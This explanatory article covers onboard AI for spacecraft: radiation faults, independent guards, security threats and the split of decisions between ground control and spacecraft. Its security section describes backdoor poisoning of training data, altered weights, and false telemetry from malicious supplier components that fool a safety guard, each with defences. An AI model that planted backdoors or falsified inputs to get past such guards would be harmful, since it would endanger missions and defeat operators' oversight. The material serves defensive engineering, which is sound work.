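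Those intervals are meant to keep the chip available and are far too long to catch a wrong docking measurement. The predictions also leave out wrong detections that persist, and the chip's external memory was outside the beam. Protons cause nearly all the predicted interrupts in low orbit. This test did not use protons, although NASA (2024) had tested the previous model with them.

Evidence from spaceflight is more limited. The commercial Jetson computer that Lupu and colleagues flew spent about a year in orbit, and two full scans found no corrupted files. But its storage drive recorded only about 45 hours of powered time, and nobody deliberately checked the graphics processor's calculations. By the failure-free formula, 45 hours without a failure can't rule out an average of one interruption every 15 hours.

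### Protecting the guard better than the network

A team can combine radiation-hardened and commercial processors. *Feasibility of a COTS GPU-Based On-board AI Platform for Robotic Space Missions* (Sewtz and Lampariello, 2025) describes a design from the German Aerospace Center in which a hardened GR740 processor supervises a commercial Jetson. The GR740 can restart the Jetson, rewrite its storage from protected memory, or switch it off over the South Atlantic, where the radiation in low orbit is strongest.

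Their simulations show why shielding alone isn't enough. Ten millimetres of aluminium reduced the yearly dose to 184 rad, about a hundredth of what Jetsons have survived in tests. But about a quarter of the protons above 1 MeV still got through, and these can flip bits. The team plans to test the design in orbit in 2027 and use it on a servicing mission in 2028.

The guard should run on the radiation-hardened hardware, because it is useless if the fault that corrupts the network also disables it. It therefore needs its own processor, memory, power supply and sensor.

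A small error in the guard can be as dangerous as a large error in the network. The servicer's filter stores the maximum braking, 0.02 m/s², as a constant. Flipping one exponent bit changes it to 0.08 m/s². At 1.5 m/s, the guard would then calculate a stopping distance of 14 metres, although the servicer needs 56 metres. A limit on extreme values might not catch this error, because 0.08 m/s² is a plausible braking rate for a spacecraft.

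Protecting the guard takes far less memory and computation than protecting the network. Its twenty constants take up four bytes each, or 80 bytes in total, so storing three copies and voting on every read adds very little overhead. The thruster electronics should also accept the AI's commands only while the guard keeps approving them. If the approvals stop, a separate circuit should brake the servicer, not just cut its thrust.

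### Detecting missed deadlines

A computer can also fail by answering too late. The usual protection is a watchdog timer, a hardware counter that restarts the computer unless software resets it in time. This timer is different from a watchdog that estimates a network's performance. On Lupu and colleagues' satellite, the lowest-priority task has to reset the timer on the main flight computer at least every 10 seconds. If a higher-priority task runs out of control and takes all the processor's time, the lowest-priority task can't reset the timer, and the computer restarts.

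This timer would miss some failures that matter in docking. If a network is waiting for a message that never arrives, it uses no processor time, so the lowest-priority task keeps running and the timer never expires. The docking network would also miss 100 measurements in ten seconds.

The guard should itself check that each measurement is new and recent. Each measurement can carry the time the camera took the image and a number that increases by one with every measurement. A repeated number means the software is resending old data, and an old time means the measurement is late. Either way, the guard should treat the measurement as missing, which triggers a retreat under the docking requirements. Signals that the AI is still running should come only from completed computations, because a separate program could keep sending them while the network is stuck.

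Engineers should measure computing times in the power mode they will use in flight. In ground tests, Lupu and colleagues' Jetson shut down after about 30 seconds of training because brief surges drew more current than the satellite could supply. They fixed this by switching from the 20-watt mode to the 15-watt mode, which changes the processor's clock speeds and can slow computation. InnoCube's network takes 38 milliseconds of a one-second cycle, so it could run much slower and still finish in time, but the docking network has only 100 milliseconds for each measurement.

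Recovery also takes time. Sewtz and Lampariello's design restarts the AI task first, then its software environment, then the whole computer. In the Zynq test, two interruptions needed only a program restart, four needed a reboot or board reset, and one ended after the team stopped the beam and cycled the power. That board took about a minute to start Linux, but the servicer may have to brake within 29 seconds. The guard therefore has to act without waiting for the AI to recover.

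## Securing the AI against attack

Safety calculations that treat faults as random, like those caused by radiation, are unreliable against an attacker who can choose what to change and when. The docking project's limit of one unsafe contact in 10,000 relied on dangerous network errors being rare. An attacker who can cause such an error in every approach raises the risk to one in 100, because the guard misses that share of them. An attacker who also knows when the guard is weakest can raise the risk further.

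Adversarial machine learning is the deliberate manipulation of a learned component through its inputs, training data or parameters. An attacker who can command the thrusters has no reason to fool a neural network, so the team has to protect the rest of the system as well. They can list the assets, work out who could reach each one, rate how feasible each attack is and how it would affect the mission, and choose controls.

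### Assets and who can reach them

For the refuelling servicer, a first list might look like this, with invented ratings.

| Asset | Who could most easily reach it | Feasibility | Worst effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | An employee, contractor or image supplier | Medium | The network misplaces the port when a chosen pattern appears |
| Weights | Someone who can write to the spacecraft's storage | Low | The network gives wrong measurements |
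| Camera and laser | A component supplier | Low | The network and guard both act on false data |
| Command link | An intruder in the ground station | Medium | The attacker flies the spacecraft |
| Update path | An intruder in the computers that build the software | Medium | The attacker replaces the network or the guard |
| Guard | Someone who controls the update path | Low | Nothing stops a collision |

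The feasibility of an attack depends mostly on access. In their 2024 workshop paper *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis*, Weber and Franke match sources of threat to the stages of an AI's life. They consider a compromised insider the most likely source of poisoned mission data, because recruiting an employee is easier than breaking in. For the text collections used to train language models, which usually come from outside, they think the likely attackers are professional hackers and states. They also count honest mistakes, such as deleting training data, as a source of threat.

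The team should rank assets by the consequences of an attack as well as its feasibility. The guard is hard to reach, but it deserves strong protection because losing it could cause a collision. An attack can also suddenly become more feasible if someone leaks a password or an interface document.

### What an operator would see

An attacker can **poison the training data** by adding or altering examples before training. This can make the network worse in general, which tests may reveal. It can also plant a backdoor, so that the network works normally until its input contains a pattern the attacker chose. The attacker can then decide when the network fails. Even passing 3,000 random tests is weak evidence against a backdoor, because a random test is unlikely to contain the pattern.

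An attacker using **misleading inputs** alters the scene, the signal or the data on its way to the network, but not the network itself. The operator would see a confident wrong answer with no sign of a hardware fault, and the image might look ordinary to a person.

An **altered model** has different weights from the one the team approved. The operator might see a failed checksum and blame an accidental bit flip. Ground teams can find it hard to distinguish an accident from an attack, and The Aerospace Corporation lists deliberately triggered single-event upsets as a possible attack. A change that follows an unexplained command session, or returns after every reload, is more suspicious than a single flipped bit.

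Stealing a model may have no visible effect on the spacecraft. The attacker copies the file, or sends the model many queries and trains an imitation on the answers. Operators might notice unusual queries or unexplained downloads. Theft can still threaten safety, because the attacker can practise attacks on the copy, and inputs that mislead one model often mislead a similar one.

A compromised supplier can deliver a component with a hidden function. Small-satellite teams often buy sealed units without source code, so they can test what a unit does but cannot inspect how it works. The component would look ordinary to the operator until the hidden function starts.

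**False telemetry from within the spacecraft** can make a failing mission look healthy. The operator's best clue is a contradiction between measurements. Suppose data from the star camera indicate that the solar panels face the Sun, but the satellite has turned 60 degrees away. The panels' current falls by about half, because cos 60° = 0.5. If the satellite is only 2 degrees off, the current falls by 0.06 per cent, which is too little to notice, but the imaging camera might still miss its target.

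### Simulated attacks and real ones

In *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (2024), Thummala, Sharma and colleagues simulated two attacks using NASA's core Flight System (cFS), an open-source flight software framework, and its companion platform for AI experiments.

In the first experiment, malicious software changed a training setting and retrained a simple navigation model built on data from a suborbital flight. The model's mean squared error rose from almost zero to as much as 8.8 × 10²⁵. Predictions that bad would fail even a crude check for plausible values, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtle attacks. In the second experiment, malicious software added random noise to footage from the Perseverance rover's landing before it reached a crater detector, which then missed craters it had previously found. The detector stood in for the rover's real landing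 system, so the test doesn't show that anyone could have fooled the real system.

Both attacks assumed that the attacker had already broken in. The first required the ability to rewrite the spacecraft's storage, and the second required malicious software on the software bus, the message system that connects onboard programs. Thummala and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with command access would probably prefer blunter methods.

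Later simulations suggest how an attacker might reach the software bus. In *SpyChain*, Vanlyssel, Sobrados and colleagues (2025) put malicious supplier components, sometimes several working together, into NASA's small-satellite simulator. The components passed testing, extracted telemetry and disrupted the satellite through interfaces they were allowed to use. In correspondence with the researchers, NASA acknowledged that missions using cFS currently lack dedicated onboard intrusion detection and access control.

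Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar (2026), in *Silent Subversion*, then used one such component to replace a star camera's measurements with false ones. The software bus accepted the false messages because it identifies a sender only by the message's label and format. The ground display showed the star camera as healthy, and the logs could not reveal the substitution because they don't record messages between onboard components.

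The 2026 study assumed an insider at a supplier with detailed knowledge of the satellite's interfaces, and it did not measure how much false data would disrupt the satellite's control. Neither study attacked a neural network, but both matter for onboard AI because the inputs a network takes from such a bus do not show who sent them.

In a confirmed attack in 2022, attackers disrupted Viasat's KA-SAT service and affected thousands of terminals in Ukraine. *AegisSat* (Li, Novruzov and colleagues, 2026) notes that they got in through a weakness on the ground. They did not need to manipulate an AI.

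Vanlyssel and colleagues know of no publicly confirmed case of an onboard component sending false telemetry in orbit. The closest real precedent they cite is Stuxnet, malicious software that showed normal readings to operators of a uranium enrichment plant while it damaged hundreds of centrifuges. On current evidence, a team has more reason to worry about its ground systems than about exotic attacks on its neural network, though incidents in orbit may go undetected or unreported.

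### Scoring the risks

Shigol, Peled and colleagues tried to quantify these judgements in *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, presented in February 2026 at SpaceSec, a space security workshop. They adapted FRAME, a method for assessing attacks on machine learning. The system's owner answers a language model's questions about how the system works and where it runs. FRAME then compares the answers with the conditions each attack needs and with published success rates, and ranks the attacks by risk.

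For satellites, the researchers added published attacks on space systems and three sets of weights for feasibility. A higher weight means an easier attack.

| Factor | Weights |
|---|---|
| Where the model runs | User equipment 1.0, ground systems 0.7, payload 0.4, the satellite's core systems 0.1 |
| Orbit | Low 1.0, medium 0.8, geostationary 0.7 |
| Operator | Private or research 0.8, commercial 0.5, government 0.2 |

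They then compared five uses from published studies. For each use, they averaged the scores of the five highest-ranked attacks in each category: attacks on the integrity of results, on availability and on privacy.

| Use | Average scores across the categories |
|---|---|
| Steering radio beams from a geostationary satellite | 8.64 to 9.03 |
| Allocating frequencies between beams | 8.93 |
| Detecting abnormal radio traffic | 8.34 to 8.41 |
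| Detecting satellite faults from telemetry | 6.26 to 7.23 |
| Avoiding jamming in low orbit | 6.45 to 6.97 |

The paper's ranking of uses is questionable. The abstract calls anti-jamming and fault detection "especially vulnerable", but these two uses scored lowest. The paper also describes frequency allocation as an onboard function in one place and a ground-based one in another, although onboard and ground-based functions have different weights.

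The ranking of attacks is somewhat firmer. Integrity attacks scored highest overall, and still came first when the researchers changed the weights for orbit. One form of targeted poisoning was among the top five attacks for four of the five uses, with an average score of 8.42. However, the researchers chose all the weights by judgement. They gave government satellites a low weight because these have stronger defences, but such satellites may also attract the most capable attackers.

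None of the five uses moves a spacecraft. A docking team could borrow the method, but it would have to produce its own scores.

### Signed updates and verified start-up

A checksum reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who can change the weights may be able to replace the checksum too. A digital signature prevents this. The team calculates a cryptographic hash of the model, a short number that nobody can feasibly reproduce from a different file, and signs it with a secret key kept on the ground. The spacecraft verifies the signature with a public key, which cannot be used to create signatures. The signed package should include a version number, so that the spacecraft can reject an old model with a known weakness if an attacker resends it.

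A signed model can still be unsound, because the signature only proves who approved it. If someone poisons the training data and the team doesn't notice, the team will sign the poisoned model. The Aerospace Corporation's *Modify On-Board Values* (2022), a catalogue entry revised in March 2026, therefore recommends checking data for unusual samples before training, comparing the behaviour of successive versions, and keeping trusted copies of both data and models. Requiring two people to sign each update also makes it harder for one insider to get a malicious change approved. Every updated model also needs new safety approval.

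Verified start-up applies the same check each time the computer restarts. A small program in permanent memory verifies the next program before running it, that program verifies the one after it, and so on up to the AI model. This stops unapproved software from loading, but it doesn't stop an approved supplier component with a hidden function or an attack that changes memory after start-up.

Li and colleagues combined signed updates, verified start-up and isolation between programs on a development board. Loading two new hardware modules took an average of 495 and 528 milliseconds, over 25 trials each. Both modules were tiny, and one was an image-processing circuit that handled a six-by-six grid of values. A program on the same board simulated the ground station, so the times exclude a real radio link. The protections worked together in this test, but the researchers did not measure how well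 they resist attack. Li and colleagues also point out that future quantum computers could break the digital signatures commonly used today, which is a concern for satellites that stay in service for many years.

### Separation and unlike sensors

The team should separate the payload's AI from flight control and block every message between them that it has not explicitly allowed. On the servicer, the docking network needs to read camera images and send one type of measurement, but it should not be able to command thrusters, imitate the laser or rewrite the guard's constants. The software bus also has to verify each sender, for example by checking a short cryptographic code attached to every message. These codes use power and processor time, so a small satellite may have to reserve them for messages that can cause harm.

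Comparing different types of sensors helps when an attacker can falsify only one. Vanlyssel and colleagues cite 63 live tests in which researchers sent false GPS signals to Starlink user terminals. The terminals proved robust because they compared signals from several satellites. A physical model can provide another check, since the servicer cannot move sideways faster than its thrusters allow.

Such checks do not stop every attack. The docking guard can miss network errors of up to 15 centimetres, so an attacker who controls only the network's output could sometimes push the probe far enough off centre to miss the latch. The guard would prevent a collision, but the attacker could make docking fail repeatedly. Operators should investigate repeated near misses in the same direction, even if each one is safe.

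### Intrusion detection and recovery

An onboard intrusion detector looks for signs of an attack, such as a component that sends messages at an unusual rate or issues commands it has never issued before. It can compare events with known attacks or with the spacecraft's normal behaviour. Few attacks in orbit are publicly known, so comparing events with normal behaviour is often better. The Aerospace Corporation has developed a system that learns each satellite's normal telemetry. An adaptive AI may make attacks harder to detect, because new behaviour could be either the AI's sensible response to events or a sign of an attack.

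False alarms limit how strongly the detector can respond. If it checks once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1 per cent of checks, it produces 1.44 false alarms a day (1,440 × 0.001). A satellite that entered safe mode each time would do little work. The detector could instead record the evidence after a first warning, switch off the AI after stronger signs, and isolate a component only when several signs agree.

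A detector that uses machine learning can also be poisoned. The Aerospace Corporation's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022) scores the notional risk of this at 18, 15 and 11 for the high, medium and low levels, compared with 14, 9 and 9 for poisoning other mission AI.

After an attack, the spacecraft needs a known model to return to. Li and colleagues recommend a "golden image", a tested configuration in protected memory that ordinary updates can't overwrite. The spacecraft must exempt this copy from the rule against loading older versions, or it would reject the backup. The exemption creates a weakness if someone later finds a flaw in the backup. The team therefore needs a separate way to replace the backup, with stricter authorisation, and should keep the old copy until the new one has passed its tests.

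### What the threat catalogues cover

A team can check its list of threats against two public catalogues. The Aerospace Corporation maintains Space Attack Research and Tactic Analysis (SPARTA), which links attacks on spacecraft to countermeasures. ESA's *Space Attacks and Countermeasures Engineering Shield (SPACE-SHIELD)* groups attacks on spacecraft and their communication links under 14 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact.

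In 2024, SPARTA and SPACE-SHIELD covered little that was specific to AI. Weber and Franke found that SPARTA covered poisoned training data and false sensor data but nothing else specific to AI, and that SPACE-SHIELD had no AI-specific techniques. Thummala and colleagues criticised SPARTA for offering generic countermeasures and for not distinguishing training on the ground from training in orbit.

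SPARTA has since grown. New Space Economy's *SPARTA Countermeasures* (2026) counts 90 countermeasures in version 3.2, released on 11 March 2026. The poisoning entries now describe backdoors, poisoned simulated scenes and models that reach the spacecraft as routine updates. The *SpyChain* experiments led to a new entry on components that work together. Via Satellite's *DHS Promotes Latest Space Cybersecurity Research in SPARTA* (2026) reports two further additions: a set of behaviours that may indicate an attack (April 2025) and a prioritised list of countermeasures (March 2026).

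ESA also funded a separate catalogue of AI security risks. ESA's *Graphical Introduction to AI Security Risks for Space Applications* (2025) summarises nine common risks for the public, but only registered users from ESA member states can read the full catalogue. These lists are useful for finding threats a team has overlooked, but not for estimating how likely an attack on its own spacecraft is.

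### Where safety and security conflict

A guard can override the AI, so an attacker may try to cause damage through the guard. The attacker can do this by falsifying sensor readings, even when the guard's software works correctly. On the servicer, an attacker who makes the latch sensor report "captured" during the approach prevents the guard from ordering a retreat. If the attacker makes the sensor report "open" after capture and falsifies the laser readings as well, the guard may order a retreat that tears the docking mechanism apart.

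The Aerospace Corporation advises teams to consider whether an adversary could deliberately trigger each automatic protection and would benefit from the result. For example, an adversary could use up the servicer's fuel by triggering repeated, needless retreats. The flight rules could allow three retreats and then send the servicer to a safe parking orbit to wait for instructions.

Requiring several sensors to agree makes false triggers harder to cause, but it can also delay or block a real response. Suppose the servicer has separate sensors that each independently miss 1 per cent of imminent collisions.

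| Rule for a retreat | Real dangers missed | Can one falsified sensor force a retreat? | Can one falsified sensor block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | Yes | No |
| Both of two sensors | 1.99% | No | Yes |
| Two of three sensors | 0.03% | No | No |

Two-out-of-three voting resists a single falsified sensor, but an attacker who silences one sensor raises the share of missed dangers to 1.99 per cent. The method also requires a third sensor and fails if the same supplier can compromise two of the three.

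Responses to an attack can be dangerous too. The Aerospace Corporation recommends a cyber-safe mode, in which the spacecraft shuts down nonessential functions and runs only protected, verified software. The servicer might enter this mode during an approach, so its protected software must include the guard and everything the guard needs for braking. The Aerospace Corporation also warns against automatic security responses that are incompatible with the spacecraft's fault management.

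Operators need an emergency override that works when other systems have failed, but an attacker could use it too if it skips authentication. Strict authentication may lock out the operators themselves if the computer loses its clock or keys in a restart. One solution is to give the override a separate key in protected memory and limit what it can do. It could switch off the AI and order a retreat that the guard still checks, but it could not send arbitrary thruster commands or change the guard's limits. The team should test the override on a computer that has just restarted with the wrong time.

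## Dividing decisions between ground control and the spacecraft

Operators can override an AI only if their command arrives in time. Before launch, the team therefore has to assign each decision either to people on the ground or to software on board. It should consider each decision separately, because a rover may need to stop for a rock within seconds but wait a week for permission to change its destination.

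### A procedure for placing each decision

Begin with time. For the ground to prevent some harm, data must reach Earth, people must plan a response, and a command must travel back. If d is the one-way signal delay, p the planning time and w the wait until the next contact, the ground needs

w + 2d + p

If the harm could happen before ground control can respond, the spacecraft has to make the decision itself, or the mission has to keep the spacecraft out of that situation. A missed opportunity can also count as harm.

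The one-way signal delay between Earth and Mars, d, varies from about 4 to 24 minutes (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). A round trip therefore takes 8 to 48 minutes, not including the time people need to decide what to do. Near Earth, d is a fraction of a second, and the wait for contact, w, matters most because a satellite that has just left its ground station's view may wait an hour and a half or longer for the next pass.

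Crewed missions need this calculation too. According to a NASA study of human missions to Mars, the spacecraft and habitats will be empty for most of their lives. During those periods, the onboard software must handle any fault that leaves less time than the ground needs to respond, as on a robotic probe.

The division also depends on which side has the information needed for a decision. Only the rover's cameras show the rock in front of its wheels, while scientists on Earth have the orbital maps and know what the mission is for. Ground control can send some information in advance, such as a map of forbidden areas, which the rover can then use without contacting Earth.

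Finally, the harder an action is to reverse, the stronger the case for human approval, if there is time for it. Photographing the wrong rock wastes a little power, but the Spirit rover drove into soft soil in 2009 and never got out.

The reasons for assigning a decision to the ground or to the spacecraft can conflict. A lander has to time its braking burn on board, even though a bad burn can't be undone. In such cases, ground controllers should set the criteria beforehand, and an independent guard should enforce them. If a decision is urgent but depends on information that only the ground has, the team should change the mission plan so that the spacecraft can wait. The refuelling servicer, for example, can wait at a holding point before its final approach.

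### Three decisions on a Mars rover

A rover driving at 4 centimetres a second will hit a rock 2 metres ahead in 50 seconds. Even if ground control needed no time to plan, the rover would travel 19 metres at the shortest delay and 115 metres at the longest before a command based on its images could arrive. The rover already has the images and can easily start again after a needless stop, so it should stop without waiting for a command.

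Choosing the day's route is different because a parked rover is in little danger, so the delay makes little difference. If planners need four hours, signal travel adds 8 to 48 minutes, plus any wait for a contact. Orbital maps show the boulder field beyond the next ridge, while the rover's cameras show the terrain nearby. A bad route can also end the mission, as Spirit's did. Ground control should therefore choose the corridor and mark the areas to avoid, and the rover should steer within the corridor.

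People should decide whether to change the mission goal, for example by leaving a crater rim for a site several months' drive away. The decision can wait for days, it depends on scientific priorities and money, and driving back may be impractical.

| Decision | Time available | Who has the information | Can it be undone? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop before a rock | 50 seconds | Rover | Yes, a stop costs only time | Rover |
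| Choose today's route | Hours | Both | Usually, but not if the rover gets stuck | Ground sets the corridor, rover steers within it |
| Change the mission goal | Days or weeks | Mostly the ground | Often not in practice | Ground |

Small departures from the plan need not count as a change of goal. A dust devil may last only minutes, and photographing it uses few resources. Ground control could allow the rover up to ten minutes a day for such observations, as long as it still reaches its evening stopping place.

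### The European scale from E1 to E4

Engineers often describe the result of these choices with a scale from ECSS, the European standards body. Its four levels cover how a mission is carried out. The example is the coastal satellite that watches a strait for ships.

| Level | How the spacecraft operates | Photographing the strait |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The ground controls it directly, and stored commands are only for contingencies | An operator turns the camera during a pass |
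| E2 | An onboard scheduler runs a timed list of commands from the ground | The satellite takes a picture at 10:05, whatever the weather |
| E3 | Events on board trigger procedures and adjust operations | The satellite skips the picture if it detects cloud |
| E4 | The spacecraft receives goals, plans its actions and replans | The satellite chooses which passes to use for two clear pictures |

The difference between E2 and E4 is similar to the difference between automation and autonomy. *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space* (Frost, 2011) describes an automated system as one that follows a script of choices people have already made and stops for human help when something unplanned happens. An autonomous system makes choices itself.

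The scale measures whether the ground or the spacecraft works out the actions. It doesn't measure safety or how much AI is on board. Remote Agent planned from goals in 1999 without any learned components, while a satellite with a large neural network for detecting ships may still run a timed list of commands. Functions on one spacecraft can have different levels, so a team should write "E4 for choosing images, E2 for thruster burns" rather than "an E4 spacecraft".

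The ECSS standard rates fault handling separately. At F1, the spacecraft puts itself into a safe configuration after a failure, and at F2 it can also resume normal operations. A spacecraft rated E4 and F1 can therefore replan around clouds by itself but may still need ground control to restore normal operations after a sensor fails.

### Sending goals instead of timed commands

Troesch, Mirza and colleagues (2020), at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), describe MEXEC, flight software built for goal-based commanding. With traditional commanding, the ground sends a sequence that specifies when each command should run, sometimes with simple conditions that allow limited flexibility. With goal-based commanding, the spacecraft works out the commands itself, using an onboard model of what its tasks do and need.

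A goal sent to the spacecraft needs to include the desired result, the limits on how to achieve it, a priority, an expiry time, and an instruction for what to do when that time comes. For the coastal satellite, the result might be two clear pictures of the strait by 18:00 on Friday. The limits might be that the battery stays at or above 60 per cent and the camera points at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

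Suppose each attempt uses 6 per cent of the battery's capacity and the charge must not fall below 60 per cent. Ground control schedules three attempts before the next recharge, expecting the charge to fall from 80 per cent to 62. However, an unexpected heater cycle has reduced the starting charge to 74 per cent. A timed sequence would still make all three attempts, leaving the battery at 56 per cent. An onboard planner can stop after two attempts, at 62 per cent, and postpone the third until the solar panels have raised the charge to at least 66 per cent.

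This flexibility makes the plan harder to check. Engineers can simulate the commands in a timed sequence before sending them, but they can't know in advance which commands a planner will choose. They have to test the planner under the conditions it may meet, and put the limits that prevent serious harm into an independent guard. They can also run a copy of the planner on the latest telemetry to preview what the spacecraft is likely to do.

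Translating a request into a formal goal adds another source of error. In the spacecraft software that Shojaei simulated, a small language model converts ordinary language into PDDL+, a formal language for describing planning problems, and a separate component checks the result against constraints. This check can reject a plan that drains the battery, but it can't detect that the goal names a different strait from the one the operator meant. The ground software should therefore show the operator the formal goal, including its place, time and limits, and ask for confirmation before sending it.

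### When contact is lost or permission expires

A spacecraft should not gain authority when it loses contact with the ground. If it misses one contact, it can continue pursuing its current goals within their limits. Once a goal expires, the spacecraft should begin no new work towards it and should end the activity as the ground specified. For example, permission for the servicer to approach might last 20 minutes, because the lighting and the target's rotation change. If that permission expires when the servicer is 50 metres away, the servicer should retreat to its parking orbit, but if the latch has just closed, it should finish securing the connection.

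A permission that expires at a set time depends on the spacecraft's clock being right. If the computer restarts with its clock a month behind, it could treat an expired permission as valid. After any restart, the spacecraft should treat permission for hazardous actions as expired until ground control confirms the time and renews it.

A spacecraft should respond differently to a long silence from the ground, because the fault may be in its own receiver. Many spacecraft carry a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a valid command arrives. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft enters safe mode, tries its backup receiver and other antennas, and transmits at agreed times so that ground control knows when to listen.

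The timer must be long enough that a routine station failure doesn't interrupt the mission, but short enough that the battery doesn't die while the spacecraft listens through a broken receiver. It must also outlast planned silences. About every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts communication for roughly two weeks, so a Mars team with a seven-day timer has to lengthen it beforehand.

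Wall (2026), in *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft*, reports that Starfish Space, NASA and Astro Digital judged Otter 24C unrecoverable after a fault in orbit. If a spacecraft works near others, the plan for lost contact has to cover the case in which nothing on board works. Its natural motion should then carry it clear of its neighbours, as in STARS.

### EO-1 and its layered checks

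The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment showed early on how ground and onboard planning could work together. Steve Chien's team at JPL developed it for Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a NASA satellite launched in 2000. The software first flew in 2003, ran the satellite's science operations routinely from late 2004, and remained in use until EO-1 retired in 2017.

People and a planning program on the ground ranked requests for images and sent EO-1 a schedule. After the spacecraft took an image, onboard software searched it for events such as volcanic heat, floods or changes in ice. If the software found one, it gave the onboard planner, CASPER, a new goal. CASPER could then drop a less important observation and schedule the spacecraft to observe the site again on a later pass. An executive program turned each planned activity into detailed commands.

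Planning could take tens of minutes on EO-1's slow processor, which was acceptable because the satellite couldn't observe the same place again until much later. The executive worked on a timescale of seconds, and the satellite's original flight software handled faster control.

The team protected against each hazard at several levels. For example, an instrument could overheat if it stayed on too long. Ground operators checked that every command to turn it on was followed soon enough by one to turn it off. CASPER planned both commands together. The executive measured how long the instrument had been on and turned it off if necessary. The original fault protection could also shut it down.

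These layers could catch different mistakes. The executive's timer would still be in place after a planning error, and the older fault protection would remain if the executive failed. The layers would be less independent if an engineer entered the same wrong temperature or time limit in all of them, so a team copying this design should check where each layer's limits come from.

A more recent satellite had to decide much faster. Notebookcheck describes a demonstration in which a satellite tilted to take an image 500 kilometres ahead, and AI from the company Ubotica checked it for cloud. If the sky was clear, the satellite tilted back and photographed the ground. Otherwise, it skipped the photograph to save storage and bandwidth. A satellite in low orbit passes over about 7 kilometres of ground a second, so it had only about 70 seconds for all of this. A wrong decision would waste or miss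 only one picture, so this is a good task to move on board.

### The AI-planned drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove routes that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, had planned on Earth. NASA gives the distances as 210 and 246 metres. Human planners usually send Perseverance a series of waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. The demonstration tested whether AI could take over that work.

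Claude analysed orbital images and terrain slope data. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, built a path from ten-metre segments, then critiqued its draft and revised the waypoints. It then wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, the format the planners use. Anthropic explains that JPL engineers had first given Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover.

The engineers made only minor changes. Ground-level images, which Anthropic notes Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor, so the engineers divided the route there more finely. These details are hard to reconcile with NASA's statements that the AI had the same imagery as human planners and created the route without their input. It is fairer to say that Claude drafted the route and people corrected and approved it.

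The engineers also ran the commands through JPL's digital twin, a simulated copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. NASA says this was to check that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also predicted the rover's positions and looked for hazards. Checking that many variables doesn't guarantee a safe drive, because a simulation can track every motor and still use a map that leaves out a patch of soft sand.

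The rover's conventional navigation software, AutoNav, still compared possible paths between waypoints and steered around obstacles. It needs waypoints because its view is limited to what is visible from the rover's position and it can't plan far ahead. This division closely follows the placing rule, since the AI on Earth had hours to propose a route from maps, while software on Mars avoided obstacles along the way. Using Claude didn't raise the rover's own level of autonomy.

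Both drives succeeded, but two successes are weak evidence of reliability. By the failure-free formula, they can't rule out a failure rate as high as 78 per cent. The drives also tested Claude together with the engineers' review, so they aren't evidence of how an unreviewed route would have performed.

The engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve route-planning time. In their accounts of the demonstration, neither NASA nor Anthropic gives measured times for the two methods or reports that the team has since adopted this approach for regular drives. A useful trial would have people and the AI plan the same routes separately, and count the time spent preparing data and checking the AI's work.

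### AstroForge's plan to send no commands

AstroForge, an American asteroid-mining company, wants to take ground control out of decision-making. Its Autonomy-1 spacecraft is meant to complete its whole mission without a command after separating from its rocket, according to a company statement of 22 September 2026 quoted in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026). The spacecraft will send telemetry to Earth, but people will only watch. The company's autonomy software, Solo, will run above conventional deterministic flight software.

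AstroForge describes this as a first. Sputnik 1 also operated without commands in 1957, but it only had to send a radio signal. A spacecraft that has to navigate and respond to faults without help would be a much greater achievement.

AstroForge explains in *Ground Communications* that NASA's Deep Space Network, the main set of antennas for distant spacecraft, has more demand than it can meet and is difficult and expensive for commercial customers to use. The company also argues that a spacecraft in deep space has to navigate around a target largely on its own and may have to divert to another target.

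AstroForge's *An update on Missions 1 and 2* reports that after Brokkr-1 launched in April 2023, the company received telemetry but could not get the commands through to activate the spacecraft's refining experiment. A spacecraft able to start the experiment itself might have avoided that failure.

Odin, which launched in February 2025, supports the plan less clearly. AstroForge contacted the spacecraft several times and then lost contact. The company's *Earning the Learnings* reports that some ground stations lacked an amplifier and could not have received Odin's signal even if the spacecraft had been transmitting. Better autonomy on board might have kept Odin working, but it would not have fixed those stations, and nobody on Earth would have known the spacecraft was working.

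Refusing all commands also gives up a protection that is easy to keep. Operators could not correct a mistaken goal, send a better estimate of the asteroid's position, or repair software that had stopped. On Deep Space 1, people resumed the Remote Agent experiment after it deadlocked. In *Flight Software at AstroForge*, Gialich, the company's chief executive, lists clear, actionable information for operators among the marks of successful flight software. But on Autonomy-1, operators could act on that information only when designing the next spacecraft.

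<br>

Removing the command link prevents an attacker from using it, but a mission can demonstrate that it needs no commands and still carry a protected receiver for emergencies. Total independence is easier to justify for a cheap probe far from other spacecraft, where the main risk is losing the mission, than for a servicing spacecraft that could cause a collision.

AstroForge plans to run Solo in shadow mode on its next spacecraft, DeepSpace-2, before giving it control. The company has assembled DeepSpace-2 and scheduled its launch for the fourth quarter of 2026, according to AstroForge's *We Built the Spacecraft*. Solo therefore had no record in deep space when the company announced Autonomy-1. After Odin, Gialich told Payload in *A Post-Mission Debrief with AstroForge's CEO* that the next spacecraft might fail too.

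Even if Solo matched the operators in 300 independent decisions during a shadow test, its true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 1 per cent. Routine decisions would probably make up most of the sample, but AstroForge most needs evidence about emergencies. Shadow mode also can't show how the spacecraft would respond to Solo's commands.

### What operators can usefully approve

Keeping a person in the loop helps only if that person has time to judge. The Space Review describes a satellite facing an approaching threat. An operator has to notice the threat, analyse its path, obtain approval through the chain of command and send a thruster command. The threat may arrive before the operator finishes. Leaders can instead take the time to approve a limited set of avoidance manoeuvres in advance, with conditions for using them, so that the spacecraft can act quickly when those conditions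 are met.

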